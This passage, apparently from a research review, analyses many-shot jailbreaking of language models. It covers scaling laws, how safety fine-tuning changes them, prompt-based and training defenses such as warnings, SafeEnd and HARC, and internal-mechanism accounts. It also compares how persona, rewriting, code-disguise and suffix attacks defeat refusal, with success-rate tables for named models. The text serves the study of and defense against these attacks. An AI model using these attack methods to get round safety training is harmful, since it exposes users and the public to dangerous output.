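Doubling C makes the attack four times as long, while halving α makes it a hundred times as long. Neither change prevents the attack if the context window is unlimited. A value of K above 1 would prevent it, because resistance could then never fall to the threshold.

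These numbers suit short answers such as "yes" or "no". For the long answers in the harmful-request tests, measured resistance was in the hundreds, because any one long text is improbable even if the model would comply with different wording. The formula therefore shows how a model's tendency to comply changes, but it doesn't directly give an attack success rate. It also can't be used for a prompt with no examples, because n^(−α) is infinite when n is 0. An appendix to *Many-shot Jailbreaking* gives a variant that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is a fitted constant, and fits better when there are few examples.

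Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues worry that models could therefore become more vulnerable as they grow. But the pattern may depend on the task, since for an older family of models they could describe results on factual questions and math problems with an exponent that did not change with size.

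### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured the formula's intercept (C) and exponent (α) at several points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less probable at any given number of examples. Neither reduced the exponent, so resistance still fell at the same rate as examples were added.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities more extreme without changing its preferences, but adjusting for this explained only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

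The researchers next trained the model directly on many-shot prompts. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts with one to ten examples and paired each prompt with a harmless final answer. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which gave eight combinations. They then tested the model with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, and the exponent hardly changed.

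Reinforcement learning gave the same result. A smaller version of Claude 2.0 wrote its own answers to prompts with up to ten examples, and training penalized the harmful answers. Using many-shot prompts for up to half of the training mixture made no qualitative difference.

In terms of the invented cases, this training moves a model from the first row to the second but not to the third. The model gets better at refusing a direct request, but whether it refuses still depends on what comes before the request. So training that only raises the intercept does not make refusal invariant, even if it prevents every attack of a realistic length.

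The protection from a higher intercept depends on the exponent. Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 1,024 when α is 0.1. If a model has a small exponent and a limited context window, the required prompt may not fit.

Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for such models, but they object that other jailbreaks can lower it again. When they combined the examples with an instruction to open with an agreeable phrase, the rate of harmful answers rose at every prompt length they tested. They leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could reduce the exponent or raise K.

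### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Defenses can also change the prompt instead of the model. Anil and colleagues placed 20 refusal examples, a defense proposed by Wei, Wang and colleagues, before the many-shot prompt. With 205 harmful examples, this reduced the attack success rate on Claude 2.0 only from 61% to 54%. The earlier Vicuna test gave a similar result, with a few refusals at the start becoming less effective as the number of harmful examples grew. Adding more refusals might help, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defense to the length of each attack.

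A written warning worked much better. A paragraph before the examples told the model that the coming question might be a trick and that it could refuse, and a short reminder followed the final request. Together they reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, and they worked about as well on shorter prompts.

The comparison doesn't show why the warning did better, because the warning differed from the refusals in content and part of it came after the harmful examples. Position may matter, since *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that placing one safety example last substantially reduced attack success. Anil and colleagues did not measure the warning's effect on harmless requests. A model that receives a warning with every question may become too cautious about questions it should answer.

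### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery later obtained a different result from training on many-shot prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 items. The harmful prompts contained either 8 to 65 examples of an assistant insulting the user or 8 to 49 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and each ended with an appropriate response. Half of the harmful prompts used invented labels instead of the usual markers for user and assistant. The researchers also included ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's general abilities.

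They tested the model with up to 48 examples, or 28 for one dataset with longer entries. Two of the four test sets contained different items from the same sources as the training data, and the other two came from new sources. The table gives the percentage of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate at the maximum number of examples, and the slope after fine-tuning of log resistance against the log of the number of examples.

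| Test set | Appropriate before (%) | Appropriate after (%) | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, trained source | 56 | 98 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, new source A | 71 | 99 | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, new source B | 79 | 96 | +0.002 |
| Insults, trained source | 4 | 100 | +0.001 |

A slope near zero means extra examples no longer reduced resistance, and a positive slope means they increased it. All four slopes were significantly flatter than before training. The slope for insults, for example, had been −0.013.

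On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original model. It also remained just as good at a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. This matters because a model could resist harmful examples by ignoring all examples, which would make it less useful. The main drawback was the style of its replies. GPT-4 rated the original model's replies better in 59% of friendly conversations and the fine-tuned model's better in 20%, although it rated none of the replies inappropriate.

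Ackerman and Panickssery also tested having a company remove the real role markers from users' text, so that an attacker has to invent labels. This alone made the original Llama respond appropriately to at least 99% of the harmful requests, though it still insulted users in most of the insult tests. Anil and colleagues, however, had found that unusual labels changed the intercept but not the slope, and seemed to make attacks slightly more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model had trouble interpreting the invented labels. If so, removing the markers might protect a larger model less.

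### How far do the two results conflict?

The experiments differed in several ways that could affect the slope.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Examples per training prompt | 1–10 | 8–65 |
| Most examples in a test | 30 | 48 |
| Measure | Log-probability of harmful answers | Log-probability per token, and judged responses |
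| Effect on the slope | Almost none | Flatter, sometimes reversed |

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the invented labels in the training data, and report that without these labels the model did not generalize beyond its training set. Another possible reason is that the number of examples in their test prompts stayed within the range covered in training, while Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery's model may have learned to resist prompts of about the lengths seen in training rather than many-shot prompts in general.

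The difference in measurement probably matters less, because dividing by the number of tokens mostly shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. However, Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line with no separate term for K, so it would look flatter whether training lowered α or raised K. Anil and colleagues name both changes as signs of an effective defense.

The results also conflict less on the one test set where the slope stayed clearly negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treat that as too long for the model, whose context window they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), so a 256-example prompt would fit.

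Ackerman and Panickssery have shown that fine-tuning can flatten the slope over the range of example counts used in training, which is evidence against the general claim that fine-tuning can change only the intercept. They have not shown that the slope stays flat over hundreds of examples. The obvious next test is to train a model on prompts with up to about 50 examples and measure both C and α on prompts with several hundred.

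Meta's work on the same family of models suggests that another kind of generalization matters too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, says that fine-tuning on safe responses that follow unsafe examples effectively neutralized even prompts with 256 examples. The Llama model that Ackerman and Panickssery started from had probably already received this training, yet 48 examples were enough to make it insult users in 96% of tests and respond inappropriately to 44% of the harmful requests in one set.

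Both findings may be correct, because Meta's test ended with a request unrelated to the examples, while Ackerman and Panickssery took the examples and the request from the same dataset. Training that works when the topics differ may not work when they match.

### Long prompts without harmful examples

All of these studies assume that the harmful examples weaken refusal, but more examples also make a prompt longer, and the length itself could be responsible. Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama and Qwen models by filling the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attacks' success depended mainly on prompt length rather than the number of examples.

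The content of the examples mattered less than expected. Harmless questions with ordinary answers weakened refusal about as much as harmful ones, and more in the Llama models. Meaningless filler text also weakened refusal. Sets of examples on varied topics had no consistent advantage over sets on a single topic, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because they used public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues used newly written examples.

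The success rates peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. A power law for resistance can't produce that pattern, because under it resistance can only fall. However, Kim and colleagues counted harmful answers, while Anil and colleagues measured log-probabilities.

A more important difference is that most of Kim and colleagues' prompts began with an instruction assigning the model a secret role. They had chosen the 50 test requests because models refused them under a harmless instruction, so the secret role alone may explain some of the attacks' success. When prompts combined the harmless instruction with harmful examples, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The experiments show that long filler can add to the effect of a malicious instruction, but they don't show that harmless text alone has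 the same effect as hundreds of harmful examples.

One comparison suggests that safety training changes how a model reacts to examples. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples weakened Llama-3.1-8B's resistance to harmful requests much more than harmless ones did. After tuning, harmful examples weakened it less than before, and harmless ones weakened it more. Training may have taught the model to treat a series of harmful answers as a warning sign, which would help only when the examples are harmful. Kim and colleagues do not test this explanation.

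### Many-shot prompts on newer models

By November 2026, researchers had tested 256-example prompts on several newer models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) used them as a baseline to compare with a different attack, on 50 requests from AdvBench and 80 from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with a rate from each of two judges for AdvBench.

| Model | AdvBench, GPT-4 as judge | AdvBench, Llama Guard as judge | HarmBench |
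|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 | 50 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 68 | 71 |

The models differ much more than the early studies suggest. Anil and colleagues found that every model they tested became vulnerable with enough examples, but three of these five resisted almost completely with 256 examples. Greater general ability doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4o, an older model, also scored 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were about as high as those for Claude 2.0 with 205 examples, although the requests and judges were different.

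The low rates do not show whether developers have solved the problem that Anil and colleagues identified. A model could score 0% at 256 examples because its slope is flat, or because its slope is steep but its intercept is high enough to delay failure until 1,000 examples. A filter outside the model could also block the prompt. Distinguishing these explanations would require results at several example counts, and the comparison includes only one.

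## Why do more examples keep wearing refusal down?

The power law that Anil and colleagues found describes how resistance falls as examples accumulate but doesn't explain why. Some proposed explanations concern what a model infers from the examples, and others concern how the examples change its activations.

### Examples as evidence

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, so identifying the kind of text helps a model predict the next word. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats learning from examples as this sort of inference. In this account, a model behaves as though it assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about the text and revises these probabilities by Bayes' theorem as it reads. In a many-shot prompt, one hypothesis is that the assistant in the dialogue refuses harmful requests, and another is that it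 complies with everything. A harmful answer is more probable under the second hypothesis, so each one in the prompt is evidence for that hypothesis.

With only two hypotheses, the calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after n examples = starting odds × (likelihood ratio)^n

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an example is if the assistant is compliant than if it isn't. If safety training has set the odds against a compliant assistant at a million to one, and each example doubles the odds in favor, then 20 examples make the odds about even, since 2^20 is about 1.05 million. Further training that squares the initial odds, to a trillion to one, only raises that number to about 40. The table gives the probability of a compliant assistant in percent.

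| Examples | Starting at a million to one against | Starting at a trillion to one against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | under 0.0001 |
| 20 | 51 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 40 | over 99.99 | 52 |
| 50 | over 99.99 | 99.9 |

In both columns, the probability takes 20 examples to climb from 0.1% to 99.9%. With the extra training, the climb starts later but is no slower, which resembles Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training raised the intercept but left the exponent unchanged. To slow the climb, training would have to reduce the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 1.1, it would take about 145 examples to overcome the million-to-one odds, and with a ratio of 1, no number of examples would be enough.

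The resemblance to the power law is loose because here the evidence grows in direct proportion to the number of examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) model the evidence as growing more slowly, as a power of that number. If it grew with the square root, the 20 doublings would take 400 examples and the 40 doublings would take 1,600, so a better starting point would give much more protection.

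### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formula for the probability that a model assigns to the next example after n similar ones:

p = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(λn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(λn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(λn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(λn)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ⁺, ρ⁻ | The prior probabilities of the hypothesis that matches the examples and of the alternatives |
| P⁺, P⁻ | The probability of each example under the matching hypothesis and under the alternatives |
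| λ | Learning efficiency, which adjusts for how informative each example is |

The formula is an average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by how probable each hypothesis has become. In the two-hypothesis case above, ρ⁺/ρ⁻ is the starting odds and (P⁺/P⁻)^λ is the likelihood ratio. The derivation assumes all the examples are identical, so the formula can only describe average behavior.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models they trained from scratch. The training text came in equal parts from five random processes, each of which generated its own kind of symbol sequence. The law correctly recovered roughly equal priors for the five. When they fitted it to the first 5% of a learning curve, it predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law. That advantage mostly disappeared when they fitted 10% or more of the curve.

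They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models on only one of the five processes and using examples to bring back the other four. A modest amount of fine-tuning sharply lowered the priors of the suppressed processes but left P⁺ mostly intact, so the suppressed behavior returned after enough examples. Heavier fine-tuning reduced P⁺ as well. DPO also changed the models' knowledge of every process, including the favored one, and all the laws fit worse as DPO progressed. Training can therefore affect more than the prior, at least in small models.

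The tests on real models covered seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Across six datasets, the average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.8% for the power law, and 16.0%, the lowest, for a logistic curve with no theoretical basis. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The Bayesian law fitted worst on harmful requests, where its error ranged from 19% to 121%, compared with at most 11% on questionnaires about traits such as narcissism. The harmful-request test measured only the probability that an answer would open with a fixed agreeable phrase.

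Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behavior, but with enough examples the unsafe hypothesis still became almost certain. They conclude that tuning changes only the prior. Their fitted values are less clear, because λ fell by more than half on the three personality tests and more than doubled on harmful requests. The speed of learning depends on both λ and the ratio of P⁺ to P⁻, and their tables omit P⁻, so they don't show whether tuning changed that speed.

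Models from 2026 respond to examples as the Bayesian account predicts. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used examples with small adversarial alterations. Twelve examples raised the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from 11% to 47% for text prompts. With the number of examples fixed at eight, the rate rose from 12% to 36% as the harmful share grew from a quarter to all of them, and from 26% to 42% as the examples covered eight categories of harm instead of one. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of variety by treating similar examples as partly redundant evidence. However, almost any theory would predict that more harmful examples do more damage, so these trends are weak evidence for the Bayesian account.

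### Drift in the activations

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* examines how the examples affect a model's internal activations. The researchers put 1 to 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request and recorded the activation vector at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They reduced each vector to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They computed those directions from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts without examples.

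After one example, the request's activations lay among those for harmful prompts. After 2, 4 and 8 examples they moved steadily towards those for harmless prompts, and after 16 they were entirely on the harmless side. The researchers think each example moves the activations a little further in that direction.

A two-dimensional projection discards almost everything in a vector of several thousand numbers. Points that look close together may be far apart in the full space, and movement in other directions doesn't show. The axes also came from short prompts, so part of the drift could reflect the length or format of the many-shot prompt rather than the content of its examples. Running the same test with harmless examples would help separate these effects.

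The drift also doesn't match the behavior closely. Qwen's representation of the request had crossed over completely by 16 examples, yet attacks on Qwen succeeded only 22% of the time at 32 examples. The request in the projection may have been unusually easy, or crossing over may not be enough to stop a refusal.

### Is reading examples like fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on harmful answers would also make a model more compliant, and the same researchers argue that putting such answers in a prompt has an equivalent effect. The general idea appeared earlier in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which rewrote the attention calculation in a form that resembles gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors.

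Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, supply the main mathematical step. In a simplified transformer block, attention produces a vector that the multilayer perceptron multiplies by a weight matrix W. Let a be that vector for the request alone, and Δa the change when examples come before it. The block then gives the same output as it would without the examples but with new weights:

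W′ = W + (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying W′ by a gives Wa + WΔa, which is what the original weights produce with the examples present. To use single numbers instead of vectors, suppose the weight is 2 and the examples change its input from 3 to 4.5. The output is 9, the same as if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had risen from 2 to 3. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to more realistic blocks and checked it on simple linear regression tasks.

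This identity is exact, but it holds for any text before the request, including meaningless filler. It doesn't show that the new weights resemble those that fine-tuning would produce.

The argument about many-shot prompts therefore needs a further step. Its derivation starts by assuming that N harmful examples act like one gradient step on their answers, then works out how such a step would move the request's activations:

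change in activations ≈ −(η/N) × Σ (effect of the weights on the activations × gradient for example i)

Here η is the step size. The formula is a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change proportional to the step. It is accurate for small steps, but the drift it is supposed to explain carries a request all the way from the harmful region to the harmless one. The formula also averages over the examples instead of adding them up. If the examples are similar, 16 of them produce about the same change as one unless η grows with their number, so the formula doesn't explain why more examples have more effect.

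A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and compare its activations with those of the prompted model. Existing comparisons on other tasks disagree. Dai and colleagues found that in-context learning behaved much like fine-tuning, but *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) found that the two changed LLaMA-7B's outputs differently, and it calls their equivalence an open hypothesis.

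### One refusal after the request

If harmful examples act like harmful training, an example of refusal should make the model more likely to refuse. The defense SafeEnd tests this by adding one fixed exchange, in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines. It places the exchange between the user's actual request and the model's answer. The table shows how the exchange's position affected attack success on Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

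| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| After the request | 4.2 | 4.5 |

On HarmBench, placing it after the request also cut attack success from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o. With up to 256 harmful examples, success stayed at about 4% or less on four models. Llama's over-refusal rose by less than half a percentage point on two tests. The starting rates are less certain than the reductions, because the results table lists Qwen's 39.5% under 32 examples, while the text reports it for 256.

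The researchers suggest that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has made refusal a concentrated, easily activated response. That might explain why the effect is so strong, but it applies equally to a refusal at the start of the prompt, which had little effect. Their formula adds the harmful and protective changes at the request itself, but text after the request can't change the activations there, so SafeEnd must work at later tokens.

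Position might matter because models give more weight to recent text when they begin an answer. It might also matter because the refusal separates the harmful request from the start of the answer. The model may then continue from the refusal rather than respond to the request, and an automated judge would count that as safe. However, Llama's score on school math problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8% with the same refusal after the question, so the model could still answer ordinary questions.

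The simplest Bayesian account does not easily explain this result. It treats each piece of evidence as only multiplying the odds, so order makes no difference and one refusal should help as much at the start as at the end. The account could allow the assistant's character to change partway through a dialogue, which would make recent turns better evidence of what comes next. Zhang and colleagues conclude that placement doesn't matter, but they tested spreading the same examples over several turns of conversation, not moving a refusal from one end of the prompt to the other.

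### Attention heads that average the examples

Anil and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, based on induction heads. These are attention heads that continue repeated patterns by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In their simplified model, early layers gather information about each example at its last token. A single head then attends equally to these last tokens and passes their average to the later layers, which produce the answer.

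With few examples, that average depends heavily on which ones are in the prompt. As more are added, it settles towards a stable value, as the average of many dice rolls settles near 3.5. To a first approximation, the random errors cancel out in the expected attack success rate. The remaining effect comes from their squares, which shrink on average in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The gap between the expected attack success rate and its limit therefore follows a power law with an exponent of 1.

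A second mechanism gives the same exponent. Attention heads usually give some attention to the token that marks the start of the text. If that token gets as much attention as four examples, it receives half of the total with four examples, 10% with 36 and 1% with 396. The examples' influence grows as this share shrinks.

Anil and colleagues tested neither mechanism. Researchers could look for such heads in a real model and disable them to see whether extra examples stop having an effect. A fixed exponent also can't explain why larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents. Arora and colleagues argue that the simplified model must be wrong because curves that level off at both ends fit real models better than a pure power law. That seems too strong, since the derivation covers only large numbers of examples, not the start of the curve.

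### Rival explanations or different levels?

The Bayesian account describes which conclusion a model reaches from the examples, while the others describe calculations that might produce it, so they could all be partly right. Bigelow and colleagues provide the best evidence for a link. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in line with a persona, such as a psychopathic one. At the same time, they added a vector for that persona to the activations. A single formula described both effects:

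log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γN^(1−d)

Here b reflects the starting odds, m is the strength of the added vector, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and d are fitted constants. Editing the activations shifted the odds by a fixed amount, like a change in the prior, while examples added evidence. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behavior at vector strengths left out of the fitting. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not.

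Activation drift could therefore be how a change in belief occurs inside the model. But Bigelow and colleagues tested personality questions rather than harmful requests, and the added vector worked only within a limited range of strengths. It had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

Anil and colleagues' work also suggests that activations can track what a model infers. They replaced the usual user and assistant markers with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". The activations for these words matched the wrong roles at first, then came to match the right ones as the dialogue went on.

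None of these accounts easily explains the effects of prompt length and meaningless filler that Kim and colleagues found. Filler is not evidence that the assistant is compliant, and it contains no harmful answers to learn from. A long prompt may also weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request or from safety instructions. If so, adding harmful examples would weaken refusal in at least two ways, and a defense against one might not stop the other.

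### Could ordinary in-context learning survive a cure?

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, such as logic and trivia questions. They warn that if the same circuits produce both patterns, a defense against many-shot prompts could damage ordinary in-context learning. The similar curves are only weak evidence of shared circuits, since different mechanisms can produce the same shape.

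Even if the circuits are shared, the Bayesian account allows for a narrow fix. Training would need to teach a model to treat a series of harmful answers as weak evidence of how it should answer next, while learning as much as before from examples of translation or sorting. This would bring the likelihood ratio for harmful examples close to 1 without changing the ratios for the other examples.

Anil and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they fine-tuned a model on many-shot prompts. Harmful examples kept their effect, while extra harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely. The fine-tuning may not have damaged the model, since the model had already learned to give harmless answers without examples.

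Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning came closer to fixing only the intended problem, since it flattened the slope over the range they tested but preserved harmless in-context learning. Defenses that add text to the prompt can reduce general performance even when they leave the weights unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues put eight harmless examples before every question, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on general benchmarks fell from 72.1 to 70.4. It fell only to 71.5 when a separate detector decided which prompts needed the examples.

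## Do different presentations defeat refusal by the same internal route?

Role-play seems to weaken the model's internal harm signal before it affects the answer, while many-shot prompts move a request's activations towards those of harmless requests. Both effects could come from the same weakness. If most jailbreaks reduce the same internal signal, developers could stop many of them by protecting it, but if each type interferes with a different part of the computation, developers would have to find and repair each part separately.

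Researchers can compare these positions by testing a tool built for one type of jailbreak on another. If the weakness is shared, a probe trained on one type should recognize others, and a defense trained against one should protect against others. A steering vector, which researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behavior, should also work across types. If the routes are separate, each tool should work mainly on the type it was built for.

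### Steering vectors that stop other jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) studied 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", which is a model's average activations for harmful requests inside the jailbreak minus its average for the same requests without it. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it responded to jailbreak prompts of many types that had succeeded before. In a second test, they added the vectors while the model responded to plain harmful requests.

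The table shows attack success rates in percent. The ranges cover the vectors from different jailbreak types. The random vectors had the same length as the jailbreak vectors.

| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector added | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13 | 66 | 34–83 | 3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14 | 57 | 43–89 | 19 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4 | 61 | 27–93 | 0 |
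| MPT 7B | 0–11 | 71 | 41–69 | 19 |

Nearly every vector stopped most jailbreaks of other types. Even vectors from optimized suffixes, which are optimized attack strings placed after a request, stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. They also found cosine similarities of mostly 0.4 to 0.6 between the vectors.

That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because every vector was computed by subtracting the activations for the same plain requests. Suppose the activations for two jailbreaks and for the plain requests are three vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other. Subtracting the plain-request vector from each jailbreak vector gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the jailbreaks have nothing in common.

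The shared starting point could also explain some of the steering results. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activations towards those for a plain harmful request, which the model usually refuses. This could restore refusal regardless of how the jailbreak removed it. The transfer test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether subtracting the vector would also make the model refuse harmless ones.

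Ball and colleagues' other measurements suggest that the jailbreaks don't all work in the same way. Most of them reduced the harm signal in the model's activations at the end of the prompt, but the size of the reduction did not predict success. In Vicuna 13B, hiding a request among unrelated writing tasks reduced the signal most, but other types of jailbreak succeeded more often. In Qwen, a villainous persona reduced it relatively little but succeeded on 97% of requests.

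*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found a similar result in models that process images as well as text, but the transfer was between subjects of requests rather than ways of presenting them. A jailbreak direction from one category of harm, such as financial harm, also helped a model resist attacks in other categories.

### Protecting one refusal signal

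Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, make the strongest claim that different attacks exploit the same weakness. They tested optimized suffixes, automatic rewriting by another language model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and templates written by people. In three open models, successful attacks of all four kinds shifted the model's activations against the refusal direction. When they reset the activations along that direction to their average for plain harmful requests, nearly all the attacks failed.

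They then built a defense on this finding. During fine-tuning, they removed the refusal direction on some harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway, so that it would learn not to depend on that direction alone. They used this removal to simulate attacks and did not run any of the four attack methods during training. The table compares attack success rates (in percent) for this defense and for ordinary refusal training on the same data.

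| Attack | Llama-3 8B, ordinary | Llama-3 8B, direction removed | Mistral 7B, ordinary | Mistral 7B, direction removed | Gemma 7B, ordinary | Gemma 7B, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 28.3 | 13.3 | 57.5 | 16.6 | 54.7 | 11.6 |
| Automatic rewriting | 29.1 | 11.5 | 43.4 | 21.8 | 29.5 | 8.8 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1.5 | 0.9 | 50.1 | 28.5 | 11.8 | 6.5 |
| Human templates | 7.2 | 5.5 | 15.3 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

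The defense lowered nearly every attack success rate without making the models noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked suspicious. This result is better evidence for a shared weakness than the steering results, because the models ran unedited during the test. But a fifth or more of attacks on Mistral still succeeded in two categories, and human templates worked as often on Gemma as they did after ordinary training. Some optimized suffixes still worked on Llama by making it answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that a direction computed from more varied text might cover those cases.

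### Different patterns of harm and refusal

Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately, which allowed them to see differences that a single direction could hide. In Llama-3.1-8B, they read the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the template tokens that follow. They compared successful jailbreaks of three types with direct harmful requests:

| Presentation | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
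|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low |
| Automatic rewriting | Low | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low |

The persona result resembles what Chowdhury and colleagues found for role-play. Automatic rewriting appears to disguise the harm instead, and code prompts looked much like harmless ones on both measures. This three-way separation is clearest in Llama. In Qwen2.5-7B, code prompts again resembled harmless ones, but persona and rewritten prompts had moderate to high values on both measures.

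The result for rewriting is puzzling because the model answered despite a high refusal signal. It also seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that the same rewriting method weakened the refusal direction in an earlier Llama model. The two teams may partly be using different names for the same thing. Yu and colleagues computed their refusal direction at the end of the user's turn, close to where Chua and colleagues measure harmfulness, so both teams may have found that rewriting makes a request look less harmful to the model.

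Chua and colleagues also examined the first 32 tokens of the answers. Both signals recovered strongly under the persona and rewriting prompts, and partly under the code prompts, but the models kept helping. Once an answer has begun helpfully, more help is the most natural continuation, and earlier research found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. A harm signal that appears later can't change those tokens and may be too weak to make the model stop partway through.

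This explanation is plausible, but the measurements don't test it. The researchers computed the refusal direction for answers by comparing refusals with harmful answers, so it is unclear why harmful answers would score high on it. The high scores may partly reflect the answers' subject matter. A direct test would strengthen the signals at different points in an answer and check when the model could still switch to refusing.

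### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If a model can detect harm without refusing, training could link its signals for harm and refusal. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that both signals are high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, before and during the answer. It also trains the model on written refusals and penalizes changes to its answers to harmless requests.

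They compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench and over-refusal rates on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. All values are percentages.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rewriting | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
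| Persuasive rewriting | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| Nested fiction | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Disguised as code | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
| Over-refusal | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well as HARC against automatic rewriting, so HARC's success there doesn't show that linking the signals helped. HARC did better on the other attacks and had much lower over-refusal. Some of that advantage may come from the penalty for changing harmless answers, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked. The behavioral tests didn't include the persona prompts from the activation study, though nested fiction is similar in some ways.

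HARC reduced the code attack's success rate by only 6 percentage points in Llama and 8 in Qwen. After training, persona and rewritten prompts moved close to direct harmful requests in Llama's activations, while code prompts stayed near harmless ones. Chua and colleagues argue that HARC can only amplify a harm signal that is already present, and that code prompts produce almost none.

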